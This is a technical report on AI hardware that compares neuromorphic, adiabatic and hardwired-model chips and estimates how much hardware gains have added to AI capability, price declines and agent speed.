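Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells communicate. Each artificial neuron keeps a running internal value. When that value crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a brief pulse, called a spike, to other neurons. Each receiving neuron looks up the strength of the connection, usually in nearby memory, and updates its own value. Neurons that receive no spikes do almost no work, so if only 5% of the neurons fire in a given step, the chip does roughly 5% of the additions that a conventional chip would do.

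The table uses figures that Katti and colleagues collected. The H100 row again assumes no skipped zeros.

| Chip | Operations per second | Power, watts | Femtojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | 33.9 trillion | 2.26 | 67 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 4.6 trillion | 0.72 | 156 |
| H100 | 1,980 trillion | 700 | 354 |
| TrueNorth (IBM, 2014) | 26 billion | 0.065 | 2,500 |
| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg University) | 52 billion | 5.6 | 108,000 |

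An "operation" means different things in different rows. For TrueNorth it is a single spike arriving at a connection, and for the H100 it is a multiplication or addition of 8-bit numbers. The manufacturing processes also range from 65 nanometres for BrainScaleS-2 to the 5-nanometre family for the H100. Even so, being neuromorphic clearly doesn't make a chip efficient at every operation. Mamaluy and colleagues explain that most neuromorphic chips use ordinary digital CMOS, so the CMOS limits apply to them too. These chips' advantage must come from doing fewer operations and moving less data, and its size depends on the task.

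Neuromorphic chips are well suited to flying drones. In 2024 researchers used Intel's first Loihi chip to steer a small drone using input from a camera that records only changes in brightness. The spiking network ran 200 times a second and added 7 to 12 milliwatts to the chip's power. But the chip drew 940 milliwatts even when the network was idle, so counting only the network's power would understate the chip's total by a factor of about a hundred.

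Language models are much less suitable because nearly every parameter in an ordinary dense model contributes to every token, leaving few idle neurons to exploit. Xu and colleagues note that converting such a network into spikes adds work, and that routing energy rises as the neurons fire more often. Katti and colleagues report a much more optimistic proposal by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which uses spikes and lookup tables to imitate transformers with a claimed 10,000-fold reduction in computation. If that worked for large models, most of the saving would come from the algorithm, so conventional chips might also benefit.

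Spiking networks are also hard to train and program. Katti and colleagues don't expect neuromorphic chips to work beside GPUs in data-centre racks soon, partly because the chips lack the hardware and software for large batches. They consider sensors and robots a better market, where the input is often quiet and small power savings matter.

### Reversible and adiabatic logic

An ordinary gate charges a wire by connecting it to a supply at a fixed voltage, V. If the wire's capacitance is C, each cycle of charging and discharging turns CV² of energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the supply voltage gradually instead. The voltage across the transistor's resistance, R, then stays small, and a steady flow of charge over a time t loses only

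CV² × RC/t

in each direction. Taking twice as long halves the loss. The rest of the energy flows back into the power supply, which swings back and forth like a pendulum, and the circuit can use it again.

The circuit can recover the charge gradually only if it still has the information that determined whether the wire was charged. Adiabatic designs therefore work best with reversible logic, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards. *RENESIS* (2026) points out that when an adiabatic gate erases information, the energy loss is similar to that of ordinary switching, far more than the Landauer limit.

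#### Frank's case

The computer scientist Michael Frank has argued for decades that this method can take chips past the limits of conventional CMOS. A signal needs a certain amount of energy to be distinguishable from thermal noise, but no law of physics requires the circuit to dissipate that energy. Ho and colleagues assumed that it would be dissipated when they calculated their CMOS ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't apply to circuits that recover the energy.

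*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) calculated what each approach could achieve with the transistors that the industry's roadmap forecast for the 2030s.

| Design | Attojoules per switching event | Relative to adiabatic |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, standard voltage | 240 | about 2,400 times |
| Conventional, 0.245 volts | 40 | about 400 times |
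| Conventional, at its own most efficient voltage | 9.8 | about 100 times |
| Adiabatic, 0.245 volts | 0.1 | 1 |

The 100-fold figure is the fairest comparison, because the conventional circuit also runs at its best voltage. Frank and Edwards doubt that conventional chips could run at such a low voltage, since thermal noise might cause errors. They expect conventional logic to improve by only another factor of 2 to 12, much less than the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimate. The estimates differ mainly because Frank and Edwards count the energy of one switching event in the roadmap's transistors, while Ho and colleagues also allow for shorter wires and fewer switches per operation.

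The adiabatic figures are preliminary and leave out the extra circuitry that reversible designs need. They are also for a chip that uses only 0.01 watts, compared with 700 watts for an H100. The advantage shrinks at higher power, because the chip has to switch faster to use that power.

#### What the savings cost

Speed is the main cost. In Frank, in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, a paper from 2005, the number of devices needed is

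n = c × (performance)² ÷ power

where c is the energy a device loses per switch multiplied by the time the switch takes. To get ten times the performance from the same power, an engineer needs 100 times as many devices, each running at a tenth of the speed.

FirstPrinciples quotes a smaller example from Hannah Earley, co-founder of Vaire Computing, where Frank now works. Halving a chip's clock speed cuts its power to a quarter, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast one on half the power. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), this could suit AI because AI uses many processors in parallel. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which shortens the wires between them.

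At today's prices, the trade would lose a data centre money. An H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Replacing it with two half-speed reversible chips at the same price each would save $1,500 of electricity but add $30,000 in hardware costs. The trade would make sense only if reversible chips were much cheaper, or if electricity were so scarce that a company couldn't buy more. A slower clock may also delay each token for an individual user, even when the total output stays the same.

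Reversible circuits also need more area, because they have to carry extra wires, store leftover results, and run calculations backwards to clear those results. *RENESIS* is a design tool that calculates this overhead for each circuit and compares it with the energy recovered. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) likewise predicts that converting from CMOS would increase chip area, although part of a normal chip is already left idle to limit heat.

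#### Test chips and simulations

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder at 500 MHz, which works out to a 29% saving for the adder. The chip's logic consisted only of shift registers and adders. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had concentrated on the power supply and would improve the logic in its second chip.

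Yin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *High-Performance Low-Power Adiabatic Systolic Array Design in Advanced FinFET Nodes*, simulated a circuit closer to what AI needs, an array of units that multiply and add 4-bit numbers. Resistances and capacitances have fallen so far that a gradual voltage change now fits inside a 1 GHz clock cycle. The savings shrink as the comparison takes in more of the system:

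| What the comparison covers | Power saved |
|---|---|
| The arithmetic core of a 2-by-2 array | 42% |
| The same array with its input buffers and power supply | 36% |
| A projected 16-by-16 array with the same additions | about 22% |

The core also takes up 1.35 times the area. Its projected efficiency is 7.98 trillion operations per joule, or about 125 femtojoules per operation, close to the 111 femtojoules that a B200's 4-bit rating implies. This is a respectable result because the simulated circuit uses a much older 16-nanometre process.

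The comparison may favor the adiabatic array unfairly, however, because the efficiency figure implies that each adiabatic unit completes a multiplication only once every four clock cycles. If the digital version completes one every cycle, it does four times the work for 1.6 times the power, and the adiabatic array uses more energy per operation. The paper compares the two at the same clock speed but not at the same output. The best support for further work is that lowering the voltage from 0.8 to 0.5 volts cut the array's power by another 83% in a simulation that assumed a perfect power supply.

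Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built and measured a complete small network. It has 16 neurons, runs at 1 MHz, and classifies 64-pixel black-and-white images of arrows as pointing up, down, left or right. Its accuracy was above 95%, compared with 98.65% for the same network in software. It used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than a simulated conventional version. Its lowest energy use was 7.8 femtojoules per 1-bit connection.

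The energy count left out the losses in the external power supply and the circuits that compare voltages to decide whether a neuron fires. In the paper's simulations, including the power supply reduces the saving from about 2.7 times to 1.8 times. The 6.8-fold figure also comes from running the chip 500 times without recharging its supply. The voltage fell during these runs, which saved energy but caused more errors.

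### Chips with one model built in

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds a model's parameters into the chip so that the chip doesn't have to read them in. Its first product, the HC1, contains only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Hardwired*, the HC1 stores the parameters in mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed in the wiring at the factory. A single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication that uses them. Ordinary SRAM holds the KV cache and small adjustments to the model.

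Taalas reports that its HC1 chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. When CNX Software (2026) tried the public demonstration, the speed was typically 15,000 to 16,000. Cerebras reaches about 1,900 on the same model. At 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 takes 59 microseconds per token, or less than 2 for each of the model's 32 layers. The whole model fits on one chip, so the layers don't have to wait for other chips.

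The card draws about 200 watts, so a token takes about 0.012 joules. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion operations per token, which puts the HC1 at 1.4 trillion operations per joule, almost exactly the H100's peak rating at 16 bits. The HC1 reaches this figure with a single user, whereas an H100 serving one user would spend nearly all its time and energy reading parameters. A GPU with a large batch comes much closer to the HC1's energy efficiency but can't match its speed. If the HC1 can process several users' tokens in different layers at once, its efficiency is higher than this estimate.

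#### How large a model can Taalas build in?

The HC1 has 53 billion transistors and holds 8 billion parameters. At 815 square millimetres, it is already about as large as a single chip can be. At that density, Gemma 4 31B would take four chips, DeepSeek R1 would take 84 chips, and Kimi K3 would take about 350. *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda*, published by etn.se, reports that the next chip should hold 20 billion parameters and that Taalas planned to let several cards share a model.

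*Taalas HC1* reports 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 at a cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens, both from a simulation of many chips working together. The speed is plausible, since it is less than half of the roughly 27,000 passes per second that communication delays would allow for a model of that design. But mixture-of-experts models use the silicon inefficiently. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 3% of its parameters for any one token, and a hardwired version would still need room for all of them.

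Long conversations are another difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 0.13 MB of KV cache per token at 16 bits, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes 13 GB. That is 26 times the memory of a Groq 3 chip, which is mostly SRAM. The published speed was measured on 2,000 tokens in total, so it is a poor guide to speed on the long contexts that coding agents use.

Taalas also had to shorten the parameters to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, as Willison (2026) reports in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*. This somewhat reduces the accuracy of a model that was already small. The next generation will use 4 bits.

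#### The loss of flexibility

An owner can adjust the HC1 with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour without replacing it. Any larger change requires a new chip. Taalas designed the HC1 so that a new model changes only some of the metal layers, which makes producing a new chip quicker than usual. It takes two months, according to etn.se.

Even two months is long compared with the life of a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced their best models within months this year, and a company that had built one of the old models into thousands of chips couldn't update those chips. Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024, 19 months before Taalas presented the HC1. Hardwiring makes more sense for a model that does one job well enough for years, such as transcription or sorting messages. It might also suit the draft models used in speculative decoding,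 since the large model corrects their mistakes.

AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that the companies expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter.

### From a working prototype to a product

A prototype can show whether a mechanism works at all. Frank says Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an onboard energy-recovering power supply, and that a chip needs both to reuse a meaningful amount of energy. Before the test, Earley had seen the design work only on paper and in simulation.

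It is much harder to estimate from a few samples how many good chips a factory would produce. Raghav and colleagues tested five copies of their chip. Three ran for up to 500 operations before errors exceeded 5%, while the other two lasted only 70 to 100. Such differences matter more in analogue circuits than in digital ones, which restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step. The errors stay small in a network of 16 neurons. But a language model passes its results through dozens of layers and then uses each token to produce the next, so experiments on arrows or small pictures cannot show how errors would build up there.

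Software is a problem for every design that aims to run many models, because engineers have to adapt each model to unfamiliar hardware. Taalas largely avoids this by supporting only one model, and according to *Hardwired*, the company has a single engineer working part-time on software.

Small prototypes also don't show what a chip would cost to mass-produce. New memory materials have to fit into factories built for ordinary CMOS, and TSMC needs five to seven years to bring even a conventional new process into high volume. Meanwhile, conventional chips improving at 26% to 40% a year would close HERMES's 3.4-fold lead over the H100 in about four to five years. The B200 has already reduced that lead to 2.2-fold.

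## How much hardware gains have added to what AI systems can do

Better chips let developers train larger models for the same money or electricity, let models reason for longer before they answer, and let operators run more agents at once or make each agent faster. Higher spending and better algorithms also contribute to these improvements. A rough calculation from published estimates suggests that hardware accounts for about an eighth of the recent growth in the capability of the best models, and about a fifth of the fall in the price of a fixed level of performance.

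### Larger training runs

To measure how much a larger training run adds, researchers need a scale that covers both old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and fit

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α is a number for each benchmark that sets how steeply it rises. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best available models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

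Training compute and capability are related by

C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe, using three generations of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by k and taking the exponential gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability:

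e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times

The paper separates algorithms from compute but doesn't divide compute further, though other estimates allow a rough division. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. In Epoch AI's analysis of chip sales, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, which leaves a factor of about 2.7 a year for higher spending and longer runs.

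| Source of growth | Factor per year | Capability units per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 6 | 0.30 | 56% |
| Spending and longer runs | 2.7 | 0.17 | 31% |
| Hardware performance per dollar | 1.49 | 0.07 | 13% |

The three contributions add up to 0.53 units, close to the observed 0.55. If electricity rather than money limits a developer, hardware's contribution depends on energy efficiency. AI supercomputers have become 34% more energy-efficient each year, and at that rate hardware adds about 0.05 units.

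Ho, Denain and colleagues also relate their scale to how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. A rise of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long. By this conversion, the 0.07 units that hardware adds each year would lengthen them by only about 28%.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much capability the remaining improvements in conventional chips could add. A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, the central estimate of how much CMOS can still improve on the H100, would allow a training run 200 times as large on the same electricity. That would add 0.89 units, a little less than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the few Llama models it is based on, and it leaves out what a developer could do with the same chips after training.

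All these shares depend heavily on k. Estimates of k from the three Llama generations range from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts hardware's contribution at 0.05 to 0.08 units a year. The choice of k changes the estimate for algorithms much more. Depending on the generation used, it implies that algorithms cut the compute requirement fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold a year, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

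### More reasoning per answer

The calculation above counts only training compute. A reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers, and when this raises its benchmark scores, the formula attributes the gain to algorithms. Hardware's share may therefore be more than 13%, because cheaper chips make the longer answers more affordable.

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 show how much a model can gain after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to reason and use tools. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compares the two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table gives each model's pretraining loss, where a lower number means better prediction of text, and its score on Anthropic's version of an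 Epoch AI capability index. The numbers come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model with better pretraining, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with no improvement in pretraining. Anthropic saw the same pattern on a smaller scale, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The test settings differed between models, so gaps of a few points mean little.

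These comparisons can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra reasoning it makes useful. Doing so requires keeping the model fixed and varying only how long it works. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) did this with coding agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images and predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agents had 5, 10 or 20 minutes to work, and for most of the tasks they had to find a suitable specialist model and write the code to run it. The experiment also varied the size of the agent's language model, the instructions it received, and how it reasoned and checked its work, across more than 18,000 runs.

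Extra time improved the results only when the agent had enough information about the task or a capable enough model. The information mattered more than either the time limit or the model's size. An agent that doesn't know how to load the specialist model can still fail when it has 20 minutes instead of five. A faster chip has much the same effect as a longer time limit, because the agent can write more tokens before the time runs out, so it should help only in the same cases.

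On ordinary benchmarks the relationship is smoother. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the compute spent on each answer until they approach the maximum, according to a 2024 study cited by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. Each further gain therefore takes a multiple of the previous compute. Suppose that ten times the compute triples a model's odds of answering correctly:

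| Compute per answer | Odds of a correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 100 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, hardware gains alone would take almost six years to provide the extra computation needed to move down one row of the table. Companies have moved down it much faster by spending more and getting more from each operation.

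The timing of recent progress also suggests that chips were not the main cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. Performance per dollar was then growing by only about 6% a year. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. An industry-wide improvement in chips would probably have reached both companies at about the same time. A new training method that one company adopted first fits the data better, although the data for each company are sparse.

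Pretraining may matter more again in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki links the latest improvement to new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pretraining loss can fall because of a larger run or better training methods, so these results alone don't show how much of the improvement came from chips.

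### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Hardware's share of the gains is easier to estimate for the price of using a model than for its capability. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell. They took Artificial Analysis's archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied them by Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on each benchmark. This gave the cost of running the whole test. Counting tokens matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

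They then dropped every model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price, and fitted the equation

log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × time

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores can't move much. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. By this measure, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

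To separate competition from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with open-weight models only. Any company can download and serve these, so a provider that charges far above its costs should lose its customers. They then divided the result by an estimate of how fast hardware prices had fallen and attributed the rest to algorithms.

| | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
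|---|---|---|
| Yearly price fall, all models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Yearly price fall, open-weight models | 4.6 times | 4.7 times |
| Difference, attributed largely to competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Hardware | 1.43 times | 1.43 times |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Hardware's share of the fall for all models | 21% | 15% |

The last three factors in each column multiply to the total, so each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Hardware accounts for 23% of the open-weight decline.

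The hardware factor looks slightly wrong. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by 30% a year, which gives a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. But the title of the Epoch AI page they cite describes a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 49%, or a factor of 1.49. Across this range, hardware accounts for 17% to 26% of the open-weight decline, and algorithms still account for a factor of 3.1 to 3.5.

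Sampling error is a bigger problem. The 90% interval for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond runs from 2.2 to 9.6, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the interval for all models includes the possibility that prices did not fall. The rate also varied with quality, from 1.7 times cheaper per year for models in the lowest band of GPQA scores to 31 times cheaper for those in the highest. Chip prices are the same whichever model a provider runs, so hardware explains most of the fall in the lowest band and about a tenth of it in the highest.

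#### Do prices measure efficiency?

The method assumes that the lowest price for an open model is close to the cost of running it. A reader questioned this when Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues posted an earlier version of the work on the forum LessWrong. A provider's price depends partly on how fast it chooses to serve each user, because faster service on the same chips costs more per token. If the cheapest providers had gradually moved to slower service, prices would have fallen without better algorithms or chips.

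Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many providers charge a blended price and still aim for low latency. They hoped that using the cheapest provider of every model would reduce the problem, or at least select companies that make similar choices. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, because if the cheapest service is always slow, the price level is lower but the yearly decline stays the same. However, the regression doesn't include speed, so it can't rule out a shift in speed over the 18 months.

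The earlier version removes the effect of better hardware in a different way, by comparing what providers charged for old and new models in mid-2025, when all of them could run on current chips. The price of an open model at a fixed score was still 3 to 12 times lower for each year later the model was released, depending on the method. The lower figure agrees with the later version's estimate for algorithms. Both versions count shorter number formats as algorithmic progress, even though a model gains the full benefit of 4-bit numbers only on a chip with circuits for them.

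Despite these savings, the cost of running these benchmarks on the newest models stayed level or rose, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer.

### Why algorithms and compute are hard to separate

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated recent gains in capability and that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, as Radar Digital reports, and some of these set new performance records. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 30,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations in three months. The reported training figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification described in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post notes that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of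 the models.

Both of Kaplan's statements can be true, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They usually can't tell from theory whether a change to a model will help, so they train test models with and without it. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 tests a year, and five of them find something useful. With four times the compute, it could run 400 tests, or run 100 tests on models that take four times as much compute to train. Either way it will probably find more improvements, and the next model will need less compute to reach the same score. An analyst who looks only at the final training run will credit the whole improvement to algorithms, although much of it depended on chips.

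The 13% in the first table is therefore only hardware's direct contribution. Hardware's total contribution is larger by an unknown amount, which depends on how many discoveries researchers would have missed with fewer chips.

Some algorithms also work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save only 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but work like a fourfold increase in compute at 10²⁵. A laboratory with the design but no large computer would gain a factor of 1.1, while one with both would gain a factor of 4. The extra factor of 3.6 requires both the design and the computer, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

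Hardware design can create the same kind of dependence. Mixture-of-experts models became cheap to serve only once operators had enough memory in each group of linked chips. Developers chose these models partly because they suited the chips, and Nvidia has since designed its racks around them.

This is hard to resolve with historical data, because chips and algorithms improved and budgets grew in the same years. Ho, Denain and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing models within one family, where the algorithms stay the same. But they had enough data for only three families, all from one company, and their formula assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which isn't true in Davidson's example.

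A direct test would be to train models with an old recipe and a new one, each with today's compute and with the compute of several years ago. Comparing the four results would show how much each change adds alone and how much they add together. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these runs. They probably already have some of the data from their own experiments, and Davidson calls on them to publish it.

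The estimate of fourfold growth in training compute may also be too high for recent models. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used for Claude have usually been too high. If outsiders also overestimated the compute used for other companies' models, algorithms account for more of the progress, and both spending and chips account for less.

### Faster agents

The main benefit of a faster chip for an agent may be that the agent finishes tasks sooner, but how much sooner depends on how long it spends waiting for other things. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, of which the agent spends 60 writing tokens and 40 waiting for tools such as web searches, software tests and file operations. If a faster chip lets it write ten times as fast, the 60 minutes become 6 and the task takes 46 minutes, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast chip could make the task only 2.5 times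 as fast, because the 40 minutes of waiting would remain.

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. It is the same as the previous section's formula for a more efficient component, but with time instead of energy, so f is now the share of time that the faster chip affects.

Measurements of f in 2026 range from about 10% to 98%. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that running the model took 71% to 98% of the time on a group of benchmarks. *SPORK* (2026) found that agents spent 16% of their time waiting for tools when working with simulated business databases and 37% when doing hard web searches. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that tools took an average of 39% of the time on three sets of coding problems, almost exactly the share in the example above. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counted the time to start each agent and its software environment. Startup took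 31% to 48% of the total, and running the model took 40% to 45%.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) studied an automated research agent whose tasks can take several hours. The agent spent 90% of its time running experiments.

The most useful figures come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), because benchmarks can differ from everyday work. It covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their own work between September 2025 and June 2026. The model took 41% of the time between a developer's request and the agent finishing, and tools took 60%, with a slight overlap.

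| Study | Share of time for the model | Speedup if the model is 10 times as fast | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | 71% to 98% | 2.8 to 8.5 | 3.4 to 50 |
| *SPORK* | 63% to 84% | 2.3 to 4.1 | 2.7 to 6.3 |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, coding | about 61% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *AgentCgroup* | 40% to 45% | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
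| *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, research agent | up to 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Requests in Zhu and colleagues' data varied widely around the average. The median request involved 28.8 seconds of generation and only 0.3 seconds of tool use, so a faster model would shorten it almost in proportion. Calls longer than a minute made up only 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. The developers were using the agents for research on computer systems, where long test runs are common, so tools might take a smaller share of the time for people who build websites.

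Even the model's own share of the time includes a part that faster decoding doesn't shorten. At each step, a Codex agent waited an estimated 3.1 seconds for the first token, then typically spent another 3 seconds writing fewer than 200 tokens at about 61 per second. Writing ten times as fast would cut such a step from about 6.1 seconds to 3.4, a speedup of only 1.8 times. Agents take many short steps because they stop to call a tool after almost every one, and they wait again after each stop. Faster prefill and quicker access to the stored context would shorten these waits.

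Better hardware would also reduce some of the tool time. If the research agent's experiments are training runs on GPUs, better GPUs will shorten them, but a chip built only for fast decoding won't. Software can help too, by running several tools at once. In Zhu and colleagues' data, agents averaged 1.2 tool calls per step, so they made little use of this parallelism.

When a person supervises the work, waiting for that person is usually the largest delay. These sessions lasted 8.2 hours on average, and developers' reading, thinking and absences took up 92% of that time. The model spent 16 minutes of each average session generating output, so making it ten times as fast would save about 14 minutes, or 3% of the session. Faster generation therefore helps most with agents that work for long periods without human input and rarely use slow tools.

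### More copies

Cheaper computing also lets a company run more agents at the same time. If the tasks are independent, the work completed grows in proportion to the number of agents, so ten agents can repair ten unrelated faults in about the time one agent takes to repair one.

Several copies can also attempt the same task. In the experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating an identical set-up, so the same agent did well on one attempt and badly on another. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A successful attempt is only useful if someone can recognise it. Telling the agents to check their work barely changed how they checked it, but giving them a dedicated checking tool changed their behaviour considerably. More copies won't help much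 if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a missing instruction.

The number of copies that a budget can support depends more on the cost of reading than on the cost of writing. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, rereading stored context made up 60% of the bill at public prices, processing new input 29%, and output tokens 11%. A typical step read well over 100,000 tokens of context and wrote about 200. A tenfold cut in the price of output tokens would have saved the developers 10% of their bill, while the same cut for rereading context would have saved 54%, enough to run more than twice as many agents for the same money.

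## Forecasts that turn hardware speed into claims about AI

Transistors switch far faster than nerve cells fire, and some forecasters infer that AI will think hundreds or even millions of times as fast as people. A company running many such systems at once might then finish years of research in weeks. The leading models of late 2026 are much closer to human speed. GPT-6 Astra writes at half to 35 times human speed, depending on the human activity used for comparison. Research also needs experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

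### Clock cycles and nerve signals

A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain typically pass on 1 to 100 signals a second. By this measure, the GPU is 10 million to a billion times faster. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a widely discussed forum post, objects that a GPU finishes nothing useful in one tick. The table applies the post's figures to an A100 running at 1.41 GHz.

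| Step | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the fastest cache | 0.02 microseconds | about 30 |
| Reading the next cache | 0.14 to 0.25 microseconds | 200 to 350 |
| The quickest possible matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| A multiplication that uses the GPU efficiently | 100 microseconds | about 141,000 |
| One token (100 layers, two multiplications each) | 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

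At 20 milliseconds per token, the model produces 50 tokens a second. A nerve cell firing 100 times a second fires twice while the model produces one token.

The post's minimum of 20 milliseconds applies only to a GPU that stays busy. With the fastest possible multiplications, the same model would take 0.9 milliseconds per token, or about 1,100 tokens per second. Cerebras has since come close to that speed, with 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6. The post is still right about clocks, since even 0.9 milliseconds is more than a million clock cycles.

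Better answers also take longer. A model with fewer layers writes faster but usually less well, which is one reason GPT-3.5 was quicker than GPT-4. Reasoning models add a second delay because they write more tokens before they answer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, took six times as long per task at maximum effort as at low effort.

An engineer who works on AI accelerators replied to the post, arguing that dedicated hardware could restore most of the lead. GPT-3 has 175 billion connections, and an H100 has about 564,000 circuits that multiply and add. Giving every connection its own circuit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. If the brain works at 1 to 2 kHz and the chip runs at the H100's 1.755 GHz, each layer would run about a million times as fast as its biological counterpart.

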